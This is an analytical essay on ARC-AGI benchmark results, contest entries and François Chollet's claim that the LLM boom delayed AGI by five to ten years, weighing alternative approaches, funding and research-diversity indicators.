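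ARC Prize's detailed results also suggest that a better record of the game so far helps a model. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. At that setting, the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from the better record.

#### Learning with fewer moves than people

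The results on learning efficiency matter most for Chollet's definition of AGI. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and that it had been wrong about frontier models. It found that these models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

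People were still cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The whole benchmark has 135 games, according to The Decoder, so the run cost about $140 a game even if it included all of them. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Action counts also leave out everything a player learned beforehand. Before playing the games, GPT-6 Astra had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People bring years of experience too, but far less of it is in writing. Someone who cares about how much data a system needs in total, as Chollet does, can accept the result and still think LLMs learn inefficiently.

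### Inside the contest entries

Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't simply pay to use the largest commercial model. Winners also have to release their code. The contest results therefore show more about which methods work than the scores of closed models do.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed ARC Prize's target of 85%. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody earned the $700,000 grand prize.

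#### An LLM that writes and tests programs

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which uses a 176-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight LLM. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that might express the rule. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On the blue-line puzzle, for instance, one copy might write a program that draws the line but leaves the rectangles alone. Running it on the example pairs would show the mistake.

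For ARC-AGI-3, each agent makes a few moves to test an idea about the game's rules. It records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful scripts in files it can read later. The model's parameters don't change while the agent plays, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and its context window.

The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, using four of Nvidia's smaller data-centre chips for twelve hours. That is three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks, not much more than a typical person takes. If each chip rents for around 70 cents an hour, each task cost about 15 cents. Two years earlier, o3 had cost $4,560 a task for almost the same score on an easier test.

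Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary choices, including how the agents work together, further training by reinforcement learning, and a lot of engineering to fit a large model onto small chips. Other entrants found similar methods useful. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize with "The Duck", a small open LLM that plays the games by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this pattern a refinement loop, in which a system makes an attempt, gets feedback on it and improves it.

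#### Small models and no neural network at all

Some entrants tried to compete without an LLM. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It has less than a two-thousandth as many parameters as Frieder's LLM, but it scored well above the entry that won the contest a year earlier.

Even smaller networks do surprisingly well on the first version. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes, and repeatedly updates both until the answer settles. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplified the design and raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.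 It learned from the example pairs of about a thousand puzzles, including those it would be tested on, but did not see the test answers.

AlexNot, Case and Danger's purely symbolic system, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using only 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. They conclude that the two approaches work better together than separately.

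| System | What it relies on | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Frieder's agents | LLM with 176 billion parameters that writes and tests programs | 87.22% |
| 76-million-parameter model | Training from scratch | 35.69% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic search plus a neural network | 31.53% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic search only | 13.33% |
| Simplified tiny recursive model | Small network that keeps revising its answer | 8.3% |
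| CompressARC | Network trained on one puzzle at a time, with no other data | About 4% |

The ranking probably reflects effort as well as merit. Frieder's LLM builds on years of work and enormous spending by Alibaba, while AlexNot is a two-person project. So the table shows what these systems can do now, but it is much weaker evidence of what small or symbolic systems could do with comparable investment.

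### Were LLMs an off-ramp?

The simplest reading is that they were not. GPT-6 Astra solved games it had never seen, more efficiently than most people. That comes close to the on-the-fly adaptation that Chollet had told Patel would change his mind. On ARC-AGI-2, the small models trained from scratch still score more than 50 points below the best LLM-based systems. Knowledge from human text seems very useful even on puzzles that were supposed to require almost none.

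This reading doesn't explain well why LLMs improved so little on ARC until late 2024. OpenAI increased scale enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score rose only from zero to 5%. o3 then scored 75.7% in the same year as GPT-4o. If scaling text prediction had been enough, scores should have climbed more steadily. The reading also doesn't explain how a network with 7 million parameters can get around half of the first version of ARC right, far more than GPT-4o did.

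Chollet's supporters can say instead that the gains came from search, test-time adaptation and symbolic models, the ideas he had asked for. Frieder's agents write programs, test them and keep files on what they learn about each game. Even GPT-6 Astra's notes look symbolic. In one game it tracked the lengths of several moving parts in its own shorthand and planned moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When ARC Prize let the model run code on another game, a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

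But Astra's notation is also a problem for this reading. The model developed the shorthand without being given a symbolic module or a list of primitives, which suggests that training an LLM can produce some of the abilities Chollet thought would need a different design. Search and symbols also achieved little without an LLM, as AlexNot's score of 13.33% shows. Almost any improvement other than a bigger model can count as "search" or "adaptation", so it is hard to say what result would have proved Chollet wrong.

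The Decoder offered an explanation less flattering to everyone in a headline that called ARC "another casualty of relentless AI optimization". A prize encourages people to work on one test, and labs want high scores on it for publicity. OpenAI used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the o3 model that ARC Prize tested. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Such practice could account for some of the gains, especially on the first two versions, where the format never changed. This explanation is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where each game has its own rules and goal, though practice at exploring unfamiliar games would presumably help there too.

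Chollet seems to have been right that making the LLMs of 2023 bigger would not be enough, but wrong to expect the missing abilities to come from outside LLMs. Those abilities worked best when developers added them to an LLM, and a lab he accused of holding the field back was among the first to do it. LLMs may still have crowded out other approaches, because a model with only 76 million parameters reached 35.69%, and nobody has given that kind of system anything like the resources of a frontier LLM.

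### What ARC-AGI-4 will test

ARC Prize has never treated passing its tests as proof of AGI, including for GPT-6 Astra. It said the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. It aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it says is a moving target by definition. That gap has closed faster with each version of the test. The first version lasted five years before o3, the second less than two, and the third about six months if the Provider Adapter counts.

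ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will test for an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize thinks AI can already work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

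The new test will have to distinguish inventing an idea from finding one by a very long search, and those two proofs show how hard that is. Many mathematicians would say that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs new ideas, however the machine arrived at them. The test may also lose what made ARC persuasive. When o3 came out, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people don't find it easy to invent something new, so a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 at tasks that most people would fail too.

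## Could the delay have been five to ten years?

The field probably did not lose five to ten years. If AGI arrives around 2030, as Chollet expected in March 2026, a ten-year delay is impossible and a five-year one is very hard to believe. A delay of a year or two is more plausible, though nobody has shown that there was one.

### What the number implies

A setback is the gap between when AGI arrives and when it would otherwise have arrived. Chollet gave neither date in June 2024. According to Summify, he later told Y Combinator that he expected AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. If that is right, a setback of five to ten years means AGI would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025.

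Other people's forecasts give different results. Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, said in October 2025 that AGI would take about a decade, Fortune (2025) reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had already reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Forecaster | AGI arrives | Without a five-year setback | Without a ten-year setback |
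|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | 2026 | 2021 | 2016 |
| Chollet | 2030 | 2025 | 2020 |
| Karpathy | 2035 | 2030 | 2025 |

Brockman's row depends on a generous idea of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also said AGI had arrived, defined the term. The Next Web quotes Knoop as saying of the same model that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

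OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and published its uninformative GPT-4 report in March 2023. Neither can have delayed anything that would have happened in 2020. If AGI arrives in 2030, the ChatGPT boom could have delayed it by at most about seven years, even if AGI would otherwise have appeared on the day ChatGPT came out.

A five-year delay would mean that the field was about two years from AGI in late 2022 and that the boom turned those two years into seven, slowing research to less than a third of its normal speed. On Karpathy's forecast, the boom would have turned seven years into twelve, which is easier to imagine. Chollet's estimate is therefore most plausible if AGI is still a long way off, which he no longer believes.

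Chollet made the remark about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Even if all AI research had stopped during that time, the field would have lost only 18 months. Most of his five to ten years of delay therefore had to lie in the future, so the remark was largely a forecast that the field would stay on the wrong path for a long time.

It is hard to find anyone who thinks AGI would have arrived by 2025 if OpenAI had behaved differently. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus make the much weaker claim that the field is wasting effort.

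### What Chollet may have meant

Chollet may have expected AGI to arrive much later when he spoke. Patel asked what he would conclude if the biggest model in a year's time scored 80% on ARC, and he said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years to solve. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% six months later.

Someone with those expectations could consistently have predicted AGI in 2040 and believed that it would have come between 2030 and 2035 without OpenAI. But if they later moved their forecast to 2030, that change would erase the entire supposed delay, which would mean the field had either made up the lost time remarkably fast or never lost it.

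Chollet could argue that the field recovered because the labs went back to search and adaptation. ARC Prize wrote at the end of 2025 that it considered reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs". OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, 22 months after ChatGPT. If those 22 months were the detour, the delay was less than two years. Even that estimate is too high, because reasoning models start from LLMs, which developers spent much of that time improving.

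Another way to estimate the delay is to start from when developers first had the necessary pieces. Knoop told Patel that the chain-of-thought paper of January 2022 had shocked him. The paper showed that LLMs solve harder problems if they write out the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning was already familiar, so from early 2022 a lab could have tried rewarding an LLM for reasoning its way to correct answers. The public first saw the result in September 2024, so scaling could have delayed this idea by at most about two years and eight months. The real delay was probably much shorter, because the models of early 2022 solved so few hard problems that reinforcement learning would have had few correct answers to reward.

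The simplest explanation is that Chollet was exaggerating. He made the remark in passing, and people don't usually do a calculation first.

#### What he has said since

In March 2026 he still blamed the models' trouble with unfamiliar problems on their basic design, "the way the entire paradigm works" (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Fast Company Middle East). He thought a model would need small amounts of world modelling and continual learning to solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. He also said in advance that a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level intelligence, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades.

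Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra got that near-perfect score with its developer's memory features switched on. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet had found progress to be twice as fast as he predicted and now expected AGI sooner, but it gave no new date.

Chollet's "twice as fast" refers to one benchmark. He had expected a frontier model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and it took six months, according to his post as quoted in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by intenex. He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people. If his date for AGI is now 2028, say, then without a setback of five to ten years it would have arrived between 2018 and 2023, which makes his old remark look even stranger.

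### Was progress faster in 2015 and 2016?

Chollet's only evidence for the delay was his memory that a field perhaps a thousand times smaller had moved faster by exploring more directions.

A factor of a thousand is far too high for the growth in researchers. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received 1,838 submissions in 2015 and 15,671 in 2024, about eight and a half times as many. The factor might be closer to right if it includes everyone who now builds products with AI, but most of them aren't trying to discover anything.

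He has a better case about the pace. In 2015, Microsoft researchers cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest to 3.6%, from about 16% for AlexNet three years earlier. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. In Klinger and colleagues' data, the variety of topics in AI was also growing quickly in those years.

But all of these systems were narrow. AlphaGo, for example, couldn't read a sentence. Chollet defines intelligence by its generality, so his preference for this period is odd. The field also wasn't especially open-minded about methods. Researchers advanced image recognition, Go and machine translation by applying deep neural networks to them, so much of the exploring that Chollet remembers was one successful approach spreading to new problems. People who worked on older statistical methods at the time may remember the field as less open.

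Chollet has also argued that falling computing costs largely drove the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. If so, variety explains less of the progress, and a return to variety would not bring back the same pace.

Perhaps he meant that each researcher used to achieve more. That is probably true, but output per researcher falls in most fields as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. No one attributes that decline to language models. The estimates of algorithmic progress, though uncertain, are also higher for recent years than for the 2010s.

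### Which approach would have got there sooner?

The boom could have delayed AGI by years only if another approach could have reached it first. That approach must also have been held back by a lack of money and people, not ideas, and somebody must have been willing to supply that money and those people if LLMs had not taken off. The main alternatives fail different conditions.

Reinforcement learning had plenty of money before ChatGPT. DeepMind, the lab best known for it, lost about £1.2 billion between 2017 and 2019, mostly from spending on staff and computing. OpenAI also worked on it for much of its early history, and in 2019 its agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Two of the richest labs in the world therefore had several years to find a short route to AGI through learning from scratch, if there was one. Sutton could fairly reply that they trained agents on games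 with fixed rules and never built the lifelong learners he wants. But nobody knew how to build those, so a lack of ideas was at least part of the problem.

Symbolic AI had even more time. It produced the expert systems of the 1980s, and the staff of Cyc, a project that began in 1984, spent more than thirty years writing down common-sense knowledge as logical rules. Cyc found some commercial uses but came nowhere near general intelligence.

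Program synthesis is the best candidate for an approach that lacked resources. One of the larger American grants for it gave a group of universities $10 million over five years from 2012, mainly to help programmers write software. DeepMind lost more than that in a typical week of 2018. But funders were already uninterested in program synthesis as a route to AGI years before the boom, so it isn't obvious who would have paid for it in a world without ChatGPT.

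Chollet's own view of AGI also makes money look less important. Summify reports that he thinks true AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which a team of 15, like the one at Ndea, could easily write once somebody knew what to write. Short code can still need a great deal of computing power (OpenAI's code for the GPT-2 network was under 200 lines), but if he is right, the main thing missing is an insight. That would weaken his complaint about money and strengthen his complaint about attention, because more people looking for the insight would presumably find it sooner.

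#### A rough estimate

Chollet puts the chance that Ndea's "symbolic descent" will work at 10–15%. If we use 15%, and assume a 50% chance that a lack of resources rather than ideas held this approach back and a 50% chance that somebody would have supplied those resources without the LLM boom, there is about a 4% chance that the boom caused a delay in this way. Even if the delay in that case was seven years, the expected delay is only about three months.

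Chollet's supporters could object that 15% is the chance for one small lab. If the field had made ten independent attempts with the same odds, the chance of at least one success would have been 80%, and the average delay would then be about 17 months. This is the best argument for a large delay, and it is also why someone who gives his own company poor odds can still think that the field made a serious mistake. But the ten attempts would not really be independent, because all of them would fail if short programs are the wrong way to represent most knowledge.

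#### The boom also helped the alternatives

The estimate leaves out what the other approaches gained from LLMs. At the time of Chollet's interview, the best method on ARC was Jack Cole's, which used a language model with only 240 million parameters and trained it further on each test puzzle. Chollet called the method "fascinating" and said such a model scores 1–2% without the extra training. Cole's method depended on tools and knowledge from work on LLMs. Case and Danger used Claude to help with the code and research for AlexNot, which contains no neural network. LeCun raised his billion dollars from investors who had just seen LLMs become enormously valuable.

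But the boom also made researchers and chips more expensive for everybody, and labs reportedly moved people from open-ended research to products. The labs don't publish how they divide their budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether basic research unrelated to LLMs gets more money than it did in 2022. If it does, the boom may have made the alternatives arrive sooner.

### The "Bitter Lesson"

Defenders of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Later their progress levelled off, and a simpler method that could use more computing power overtook them. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with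 a massive search through possible moves, which disappointed people who had tried to make computers understand chess as humans do. Since computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concluded that researchers should prefer general methods that improve with more computation, and he named search and learning as two such methods.

If he is right, the boom helped greatly by paying for an enormous amount of computing power, and clever alternatives would have achieved little on the machines of 2015. The essay also suggests a limit on the delay, because if the arrival of AGI depends mostly on cheap computation, the choice of method in any one year can't change the date much.

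Chollet reasonably answers that search is half of Sutton's lesson. Until late 2024 the labs put most of their effort into learning from text and did much less with search, and scores on ARC barely moved. Program synthesis is a form of search, so Sutton's essay gives it some support. But a program search that relies on human-chosen primitives has exactly the weakness Sutton describes, and Ndea has yet to show that its systems can find their own primitives.

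Sutton's own views also make "The Bitter Lesson" awkward for people who sell LLMs to cite. Fortune reports that he called LLMs a "dead end" a few weeks before Karpathy gave his forecast. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, just as search overtook hand-written chess knowledge. "The Bitter Lesson" also describes which methods won in the end, not how long the field took to notice. Speech recognition could have been ten years late and still fit the pattern.

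In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus wrote that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the games it was playing, after he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. If OpenAI got the idea from his tradition, the field could perhaps have had it sooner by listening to him, but there was less to gain from listening if the ability emerged as OpenAI trained a better LLM. It is hard to tell which happened because, as Marcus complained, outsiders don't know how Astra works. He also said the key question is how robust the ability is.

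### What AI researchers thought, and what happened next

The best-known evidence that experts doubt the LLM path is a survey for the March 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on the future of AI research. In its most quoted result, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities.

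In November 2026, twenty months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. ARC Prize cites the proof as an example of how well AI can now work through formally stated problems. Probably few of the 361 doubters expected such a result from an LLM-based system by the end of 2026.

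They could still be right about AGI. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics a good subject for reinforcement learning, and Marcus suspects that the new models do best in fields like this. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's performance is very uneven. It solved two of 68 open mathematical problems in a new test, at up to $300 an attempt, but did worse than its predecessor on banking support and on reasoning over long documents. Its hallucination rate in a test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from 92%.

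The survey is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were very new, so some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean bigger text predictors, while others may have included reinforcement learning. The labs have since changed their methods a lot, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says better algorithms contributed more than anything else. Respondents who expected scaling to need help from new ideas can reasonably claim they were right.

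Forecasters have generally been too cautious about AI recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. This is a reason to give the experts' doubts about AGI less weight than in 2025, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

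The survey provides very little evidence about a delay. Someone can believe that scaling will never produce AGI and that nothing else would have produced it by now. To test Chollet's claim, the AAAI would have had to ask researchers how much sooner AGI would come if the field had spread its effort more widely, and few of them would have had a good basis for answering.

### Would a delay have been a bad thing?

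Chollet treats the delay as a loss, but many people who worry about the dangers of AGI would welcome it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered part of this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, because more people can use published discoveries. He was more worried about the period when somebody is close to building very advanced AI. If everyone shares code and scientific results, competitors stay close together, and a developer with rivals just behind can't easily slow down for safety.

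Suppose the leading lab has a 12-month lead and wants to spend six months on extra safety work. It can do so and still finish first. If open publication cuts its lead to three months, it has to choose between the safety work and winning. On this argument, the secrecy that Chollet dislikes could give the leading lab time for caution, provided the lab uses the time that way. Bostrom still thought it was good to be open about safety methods and a developer's goals.

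Bostrom also pointed out that the answer depends on whom one wants to help. About 60 million people die every year. If AGI would quickly lead to far better medicine, a five-year delay would be a disaster for many people alive today. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would see it differently. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, far longer than Chollet's five to ten years.

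A week after OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, released an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed it, so someone can think both that LLMs are crowding out better ideas and that the labs should slow down. Most AI researchers seem less worried. In the AAAI survey, about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people know how to control AGI fully.

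The choice of approach could affect safety even if it doesn't change when general intelligence arrives. Case and Danger say that people can read every step of AlexNot's reasoning, which they present as a security advantage. LeCun's world models make predictions in the form of lists of numbers that nobody can read. LLMs fall in between, since they write out their reasoning in words but those words don't always reflect how they reached the answer. The neglect of program synthesis might therefore have harmed safety more than it slowed progress.

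Chollet's idea that AGI may need fewer than 10,000 lines of code also makes a delay worrying. Somebody who finds the right program in 2030 could start millions of copies almost at once if it runs well on the chips that companies bought for LLMs. If somebody had found it in 2016, the world would have had time to get used to it while computing power slowly grew.

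## What would show that research diversity is changing?

By late 2026, investors had put billions of dollars into labs that hope to replace LLMs, but there was little sign yet that computing power and researchers were shifting to alternatives, or that test results were beginning to favor them. Any one of these measures can mislead, so it helps to track several.

| Indicator | What to count | What would mean more diversity |
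|---|---|---|
| Private money | Money raised each year by labs with a different base from an LLM | It grows faster than money for LLMs and reaches more labs |
| Computing power | The share of training and experiments that goes to other approaches | The share rises for several years |
| People | What researchers work on two years after a PhD or a job change | More people switch away from LLMs than towards them |
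| Public money, shared computing and prizes | Support for projects without an LLM base | Funders back approaches that companies ignore, for years at a time |
| Results | The best score without a pretrained LLM, next to the best score with one | The gap shrinks on tests of more than one skill |
| Published methods | The facts an outsider needs to rebuild a model, and reports of what failed | The leading labs publish more of both |

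The base of a system is the part that learns and stores most of its knowledge. A lab that adds search or memory to an LLM is doing something new, but it still depends on LLMs, so it should be counted separately from a lab that uses a base other than an LLM.

### Money for new labs

LeCun's AMI Labs is the clearest case of investors backing an alternative to large language models. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that he was seeking €500 million, or about $586 million. By March the company had raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before their investment. LeCun raised nearly twice what he had sought, so a lack of money is probably not holding back world models, at least when a Turing Award winner is raising the funds.

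David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1.1 billion in the spring of 2026, plans to move even further from LLMs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a system that will learn everything from its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." Sequoia is an investor, so it has a strong incentive to make the company sound original, and Ineffable has yet to show that its plan works.

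The sums for the other labs below come from press reports and the labs' own statements.

| Lab | Money raised | Rival base or LLM with additions? |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | $1.03 billion | Rival base: world models that learn mainly from images and video |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | About $1.1 billion | Rival base: reinforcement learning from scratch |
| Ndea (Chollet and Knoop) | Not public | Rival base: program synthesis, with neural networks to guide it |
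| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | About $1.2 billion | Neither: models that generate 3D scenes |
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | About $3 billion | Unknown: the lab has not described its method |

Of the roughly $6.3 billion in known funding, only $2.1 billion clearly went to alternatives to large language models. OpenAI alone raised more than $100 billion in a single round in early 2026, and AMI and Ineffable together raised about 2% of that amount. OpenAI spends much of its money on serving customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller, though still enormous. But neither AMI nor Ineffable existed at the end of 2024.

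These totals can be misleading because companies use the same label for different work. World Labs and AMI both say they build world models, but World Labs produces scenes for people to explore, while AMI wants to help machines plan. Adding up all the "world model" money will overstate support for LeCun's approach.

An investor's identity is also weaker evidence of a change in research diversity than it seems. Bloomberg Government lists Nvidia among AMI's backers, but Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, and it sells chips to nearly everybody in AI, so it can profit from AMI's experiments even if they fail.

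Finally, a list of start-ups leaves out what large companies spend internally. Meta released the models from *RoboJEPA*, the largest test of LeCun's approach so far, and a table of funding rounds would include none of that work.

### Computing power

Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their computing power goes to approaches other than LLMs. The sizes of published training runs allow a rough comparison. The harder tasks in *RoboJEPA* took a little over 10²² operations, while Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶. A frontier LLM probably uses thousands of times as much computation as the biggest JEPA.

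AMI could afford to close that gap. At $3 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, half of its $1.03 billion would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. AMI would be unwise to spend all of that on one run, because it also needs to pay for staff and many earlier experiments. But if it publishes no training run larger than 10²³ operations by the end of 2027, lack of money will not be a good explanation.

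Chips could also begin to suit other approaches better. NVIDIA has announced an "engineering-level collaboration" with Ineffable to design infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. This is more interesting than another investment would be because methods that fit the available machines tend to win, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery. An agent that learns continuously has to act, observe the result and update itself repeatedly, which is quite different from reading a fixed set of text. However, LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, so better machines for it might help them just as much.

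That overlap makes the share hard to measure. A lab could truthfully report that half its computation goes to reinforcement learning when all of that work is training LLMs to reason. The count therefore has to classify work by the underlying model, whatever the training method.

Computing power is also a poor measure of how much research is being done on program synthesis. AlexNot runs for 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, so the field could be full of such projects without visibly changing the total computing power used. If other approaches used a rising share of computing power, that would be good evidence of more diversity, but a low share doesn't prove that anyone has neglected a method that needs little of it.

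### Where researchers go

Since 2024, Sutskever, LeCun and Silver have left large companies to start their own labs. These departures are weaker evidence of a change in research diversity than they seem, because LeCun was already working on world models at Meta and Silver on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and both have kept those approaches.

Suppose AMI hires ten world-model researchers from Meta, and Meta replaces them with ten people who work on LLMs. News stories would describe ten people leaving Big Tech for an alternative, but the field would have as many people working on world models as before and ten more working on LLMs.

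It would therefore be useful to count switches between approaches. For example, somebody could randomly sample 500 new AI PhDs each year and check what they were working on two years later. The best existing figure, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, is six years old and doesn't show what they worked on.

In July 2026, Heath headed his notes from the Open Frontier meeting with the conclusion that "the talent drain is real". This reflected the mood among people who had come to discuss that worry, and nobody there appears to have presented a count of researchers by approach. Such a count would be hard to make from papers alone because people who join a secretive lab often stop publishing, so the data would miss the researchers most likely to have moved to frontier LLMs.

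### Public money and prizes

Public funders matter most for ideas that companies have no reason to pay for yet. In Acemoglu's model, companies neglect technologies that will become profitable later, even when they expect those technologies to prevail, so a grant to another LLM project does little to correct that neglect.

In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a proposed programme that might help new AI methods. The Scientist reports that it would fund multidisciplinary teams outside universities to develop working prototypes towards commercial products. A new AI method needs a convincing large demonstration at a similar stage. But the programme covers technology in general, and a method such as Ndea's symbolic descent would first need a prototype.

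The United States has also run a pilot since 2024 that gives academics time on shared computers. The organisers know who received the time and for what, so they could publish how many hours went to each research approach. Without that breakdown, readers can't tell whether the pilot is supporting a wider range of research or just letting more universities fine-tune LLMs.

Some government money reaches the new labs as investment. Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, backed AMI's funding round, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. Temasek wants a return, so its money belongs with private investment. Also counting it as public research funding would make support look broader than it is.

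#### Did ARC Prize widen research?

Chollet and Knoop set up ARC Prize partly to draw people away from scaling LLMs, so it is a direct test of whether a prize can make a field's research more diverse. The prize did attract people. The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize and the 2026 figures from Faisal.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers | 90 | 708 |

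Some of this growth came from the increase from one main contest to two in 2026. Better coding agents must also have made it easier to enter, and perhaps to write a paper. Even so, nearly six times as many teams is a big response to a contest that awarded just under $1 million, about a thousandth of what AMI's investors put in.

Those teams' systems are less encouraging for Chollet, because a prize meant to reduce the field's dependence on LLMs paid them to find better ways of using LLMs. Frieder used Alibaba's LLM for both contests and ran it with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Tufa Labs also used an Alibaba model when it won the first mid-contest prize for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that the team credited better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made its system worse, a small example of the bitter lesson.

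A contest for the highest score was almost bound to favor LLMs, because entrants have a reason to start with the best base available, which by 2026 was an LLM. The contest's separate awards for papers have done more to support other approaches. In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC, neither of which uses a pretrained LLM, won two of the three top paper awards. Faisal reports that first place in 2026 went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code.

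The organisers could support alternatives to LLMs more directly by offering a separate prize for systems that contain no pretrained LLM. They already require winners to share their methods, so adding another condition would fit their approach.

### Results without a pretrained LLM

Good results would do more than money to persuade researchers that another approach is worth their time. The best 2026 figure for such an approach on ARC-AGI-2 is 35.69%, from a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The contest winner scored 91.25%. A year earlier, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8%, while the winner, NVARC, which used a small LLM, scored 24.03% according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

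It took about a year for a system trained from scratch to overtake the previous winner, which is surprisingly quick. But over the same period, the gap between systems trained from scratch and the best system grew from 16 percentage points to 56. Critics and defenders of LLMs can each pick the comparison they prefer, but the gap is the better guide to whether anybody would switch.

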